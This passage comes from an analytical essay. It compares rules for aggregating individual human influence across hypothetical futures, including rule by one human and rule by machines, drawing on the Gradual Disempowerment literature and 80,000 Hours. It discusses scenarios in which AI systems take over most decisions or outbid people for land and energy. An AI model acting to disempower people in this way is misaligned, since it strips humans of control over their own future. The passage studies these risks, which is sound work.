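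| B and D | B | D | 0.15 |
| C and E | E | C | 1.07 |
| A and E | E | A | 1.25 |
| D and E | E | D | 6.6 |

Four of the seven verdicts change at ξ values of 0.15 or less. Above that, people who accept the bounded rule can disagree about ξ and still agree that B is the worst of the five futures. The remaining dispute is about E, and whether large gains for nine people can justify leaving one person behind. Reasonable people often have similar disagreements about schools and hospitals.

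The comparison between B and D matters most for AI because it is between a world with one human ruler and a world where machines have taken over most decisions. A ξ of 0.15 is slight in the sense that an extra bit for someone with 1 bit counts only about 11% more than an extra bit for someone with 2. But the difference compounds, so an extra bit for an ordinary person in B counts more than 50 times as much as one for the ruler. In Atkinson's family the verdict changes at an ε of about 0.63, which is harder to call slight. Someone can therefore reasonably be unsure whether B or D is better, even if they are sure that A is better than B.

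The disagreement about B and D also depends on there being only ten people. With 40 people, one of whom rules with 40 bits, B would total 79 bits and D would total 80, so even the total rule would rank D higher. In general, B has the higher total only if the ruler's bits exceed the number of people by more than one. In a population of eight billion, the ruler would need over eight billion bits, which is more decisions than one person could make in a lifetime. If a measure counts only the decisions a ruler could make personally, the total rule also ranks a worldwide dictatorship below a worldwide version of D.

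This result may not hold, because a ruler could instruct AI systems to make the decisions. Whether those decisions count as the ruler's influence depends on how well the systems do what the ruler would have wanted.

### The typical person

Some people doubt that losing control to machines would change much for most of humanity. A typical worker already has no say in interest rates, what scientists study or how an app recommends videos. If machines replaced the bankers, scientists and engineers who make these decisions, the worker would have about as little say as before. Most people also live reasonably happy lives without steering history.

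This argument is based on something like the median person's influence, so it leaves out the tenth person in A, who falls from 10 bits to 2 if A turns into D. Those who lose most are the people who run things now, and a reader may feel that their loss hardly matters. But the median also falls, from 4 bits to 2, so the median rule alone doesn't support the conclusion. The argument works only with a narrower measure that counts influence over large public matters and leaves out choices about work, family and home. On that measure, a typical person may already have close to zero bits.

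Each person can have almost no influence even when everyone together has a great deal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, report that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP and that around 60% of GDP goes to labour. No single shopper or worker affects the economy much, but together they determine most of what it produces. Voting works in the same way. If 100 million people voted at random, one vote would decide the result about once in 12,500 elections. If election results were ignored, the median voter's individual influence would therefore fall by almost nothing, even though the electorate would have lost its choice entirely.

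Many people are happy with little influence, but this is a point about welfare. It might show that disempowerment is easier to bear than it sounds, but only if AI systems keep treating people well. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last once institutions no longer needed people. In their more extreme scenario, people in a rich economy can no longer afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. Two people can use the same aggregation rule and still disagree completely if one expects this outcome and the other expects comfortable dependence.

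### Machines in charge, or a few people

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, argues that the paper's most convincing scenarios either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what people intend, or end with power concentrated among humans. If machines do all the work, people stop earning wages, but a small fraction still own the assets and receive the income. The leaders of a few dominant states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control, and they would be few enough to coordinate. The notes include a guess that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

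This is mainly a prediction that something like B is more likely than something like D. It isn't a claim that B is acceptable, and the notes describe extreme concentration as a serious risk. Whether the prediction is reassuring depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose someone who expected D is persuaded that B is ten times as likely as D. The average influence they expect rises from 2 bits to 4.6, but the equally distributed equivalent they expect, using Atkinson's rule with ε = 1, falls from 2 bits to 1.5.

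Another disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues concerns redistribution. According to the notes, even if AI systems earned high wages, people could tax that income at more than 50% and share it out. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes people more dependent on the state. A government needs its citizens' cooperation less when it no longer lives on their taxes, and it gains leverage over them when it hands out the proceeds of AI. Redistribution could therefore give everyone an equal income without any control over whether the payments continue, and the distribution of influence might resemble D more than C. The disagreement depends on whether citizens could still remove a government they no longer fund, which the aggregation rule doesn't affect.

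According to the notes, handing decisions to AI may not be bad, because a well-aligned system might be less selfish and more competent than human leaders, and delegating to it could increase people's effective control. This seems right if people can still redirect the system, because they then have influence through it. In D, by assumption, they can't, which is why each person has only 2 bits. If one person describes an automated government as D and another describes the same government as C, they may disagree only about whether its citizens could overrule it.

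### Objecting to concentrated power, and defending it

80,000 Hours gives some weight to the simple intuition that it is wrong to hand the future to a few people, and describes its more specific arguments as more brittle. Some of these would apply even if the ruler were kind. On some philosophical views, justice and political empowerment are valuable in themselves. A future shaped by a few people would also reflect a narrower range of values, and might make one group's moral mistakes permanent.

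Other arguments are predictions about what the powerful would do. People willing to seize power may well have other bad traits, and once their position was secure, they would have no incentive to keep their promises. Strikes and uprisings would be useless against an automated economy and army. After a ruler died, their AI systems could preserve their values.

The claim that concentration disempowers almost everyone follows from the list of influences in B under the median rule, the bounded rule or maximin, without any of these predictions. Only the further claim that concentration would be *terrible* for almost everyone depends on them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a ruler with no fear of rebellion would have less reason for repression.

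Some people go further and argue that concentrated control might be the safest available outcome. If millions of people had AI systems that could design new weapons, one reckless person could do enormous harm. Preventing this might require surveillance so thorough that it would concentrate power anyway. A single ruler with a loyal and extremely capable AI system would have no rivals to fear, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. On this view, most people would behave well in that position, and might improve with time.

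80,000 Hours partly agrees, because a monopoly on advanced AI could reduce the pressure to neglect safety and make the misuse of dangerous technology less likely. But it points out that the struggle to gain that monopoly could make powerful actors take more risks, and that regulation and international agreements can also help manage these dangers. There is little evidence for the prediction that secure power makes people kinder, because nobody has ever held power that secure.

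The case for concentration rests on predictions about survival and welfare, so people can accept it without thinking that the ruler's subjects are empowered. Even someone who cares only about influence could accept it if the alternative were dangerous enough, because the dead have no influence. Suppose the choice is between B for certain and a gamble that leads either to A or to everyone's death. How likely must extinction be before B is the better choice?

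| Rule | Chance of extinction needed to prefer B |
|---|---|
| Total or average | None |
| Bounded trade-off, ξ = 1, with its penalty for risk | 42% |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 67% |
| Maximin | 75% |

The figures for Atkinson's rule and maximin compare expected scores, counting the dead as zero. Heitzig and Potham's figure is lower because their method (with ρ and η also set to 1) penalizes uncertain futures as well as unequal ones. Under these rules, someone averse to inequality would accept B only if their forecast for widely shared AI were very bleak. Someone who cares only about welfare and trusts the ruler might accept B even if they thought widely shared AI was far less risky.

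### The rules that proposed metrics contain

Several researchers have proposed ways to track human influence as AI spreads. Each metric either includes an aggregation rule or needs one and lacks it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from both labour and capital. The human share is whatever remains, so the metric applies the total rule to shares, adding up all humans' economic influence regardless of how they divide it. If one person bought everything that other humans own, AI's share wouldn't change.

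Measuring influence in shares also gives different results from totalling it in bits. If the economy grows tenfold while AI's share rises from zero to 80%, humans have twice as much as before but only a fifth of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". It matters most where people and machines compete for the same land, energy or political attention, and less where people can buy what they want without competing for it.

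AI's share is also unclear when a human owns the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to humans as the owners of capital. AI's share in B might therefore be zero if counted by ownership, because everything the machines produce belongs to the ruler, but close to 100% if counted by who does the work. Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which would probably be high in B. Their suggestion to measure how far democratic processes still affect outcomes comes closest to detecting a ruler, whom a government could miss if it tracked only the economic figures.

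In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) represent human agency by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means people have no meaningful influence and 1 means they have strong influence. They acknowledge that the number isn't calibrated and doesn't specify how influence is distributed. Anyone who wants to calculate it must therefore choose a rule for combining individual influence. If 8 bits per person counts as 1, D scores 0.25 under each of the average rule, Atkinson's rule with ε = 1 and maximin. B scores 0.61 under the average rule, 0.18 under Atkinson's and 0.13 under maximin.

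This gap could change an estimate of existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent loss of meaningful human agency as one of three existential outcomes, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. Suppose the probability of permanent rule by one person is 10%, and that of permanent rule by machines is 1%. Two analysts who agree on these forecasts could still put the probability of permanent disempowerment at 11% or 1%, depending on whether they count rule by one person as a loss of agency.

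They also separate people's current agency from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently, which is useful for B and D. A society where people have delegated a great deal but can take it back is in a much better position than one with the same score where they can't, and none of the rules in the first table distinguishes the two.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a composite measure of how AI shifts power between the main groups involved with it, such as technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. For each pair of groups, the index would describe the resources one group has for influencing the other, the means it can use, which of the other's actions it can affect, and by how much. Kim and colleagues recommend settling the details through repeated rounds of expert consultation, so the experts would set any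 weights.

The index measures power over others rather than individual influence. It also treats civil society, which includes the whole public, as one group. It would register a company gaining power over most citizens, but it might not register a shift of power from poor citizens to rich ones.

Because the index tracks disparities, its results would also differ from those of a rule that scores levels. As a rough analogy, the gap between the most and least influential person is zero in C and D, 6 bits in A, 6.5 in E and 39 in B. C and D tie for first place, although everyone in C has more than twice as many bits as anyone in D. Kim and colleagues don't treat zero disparity as the goal, since some differences in power are desirable, such as a government's power to regulate companies. But a disparity index would need to be used with a measure like AI's share of GDP to distinguish C from D,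 and AI's share of GDP wouldn't distinguish A from B on its own.
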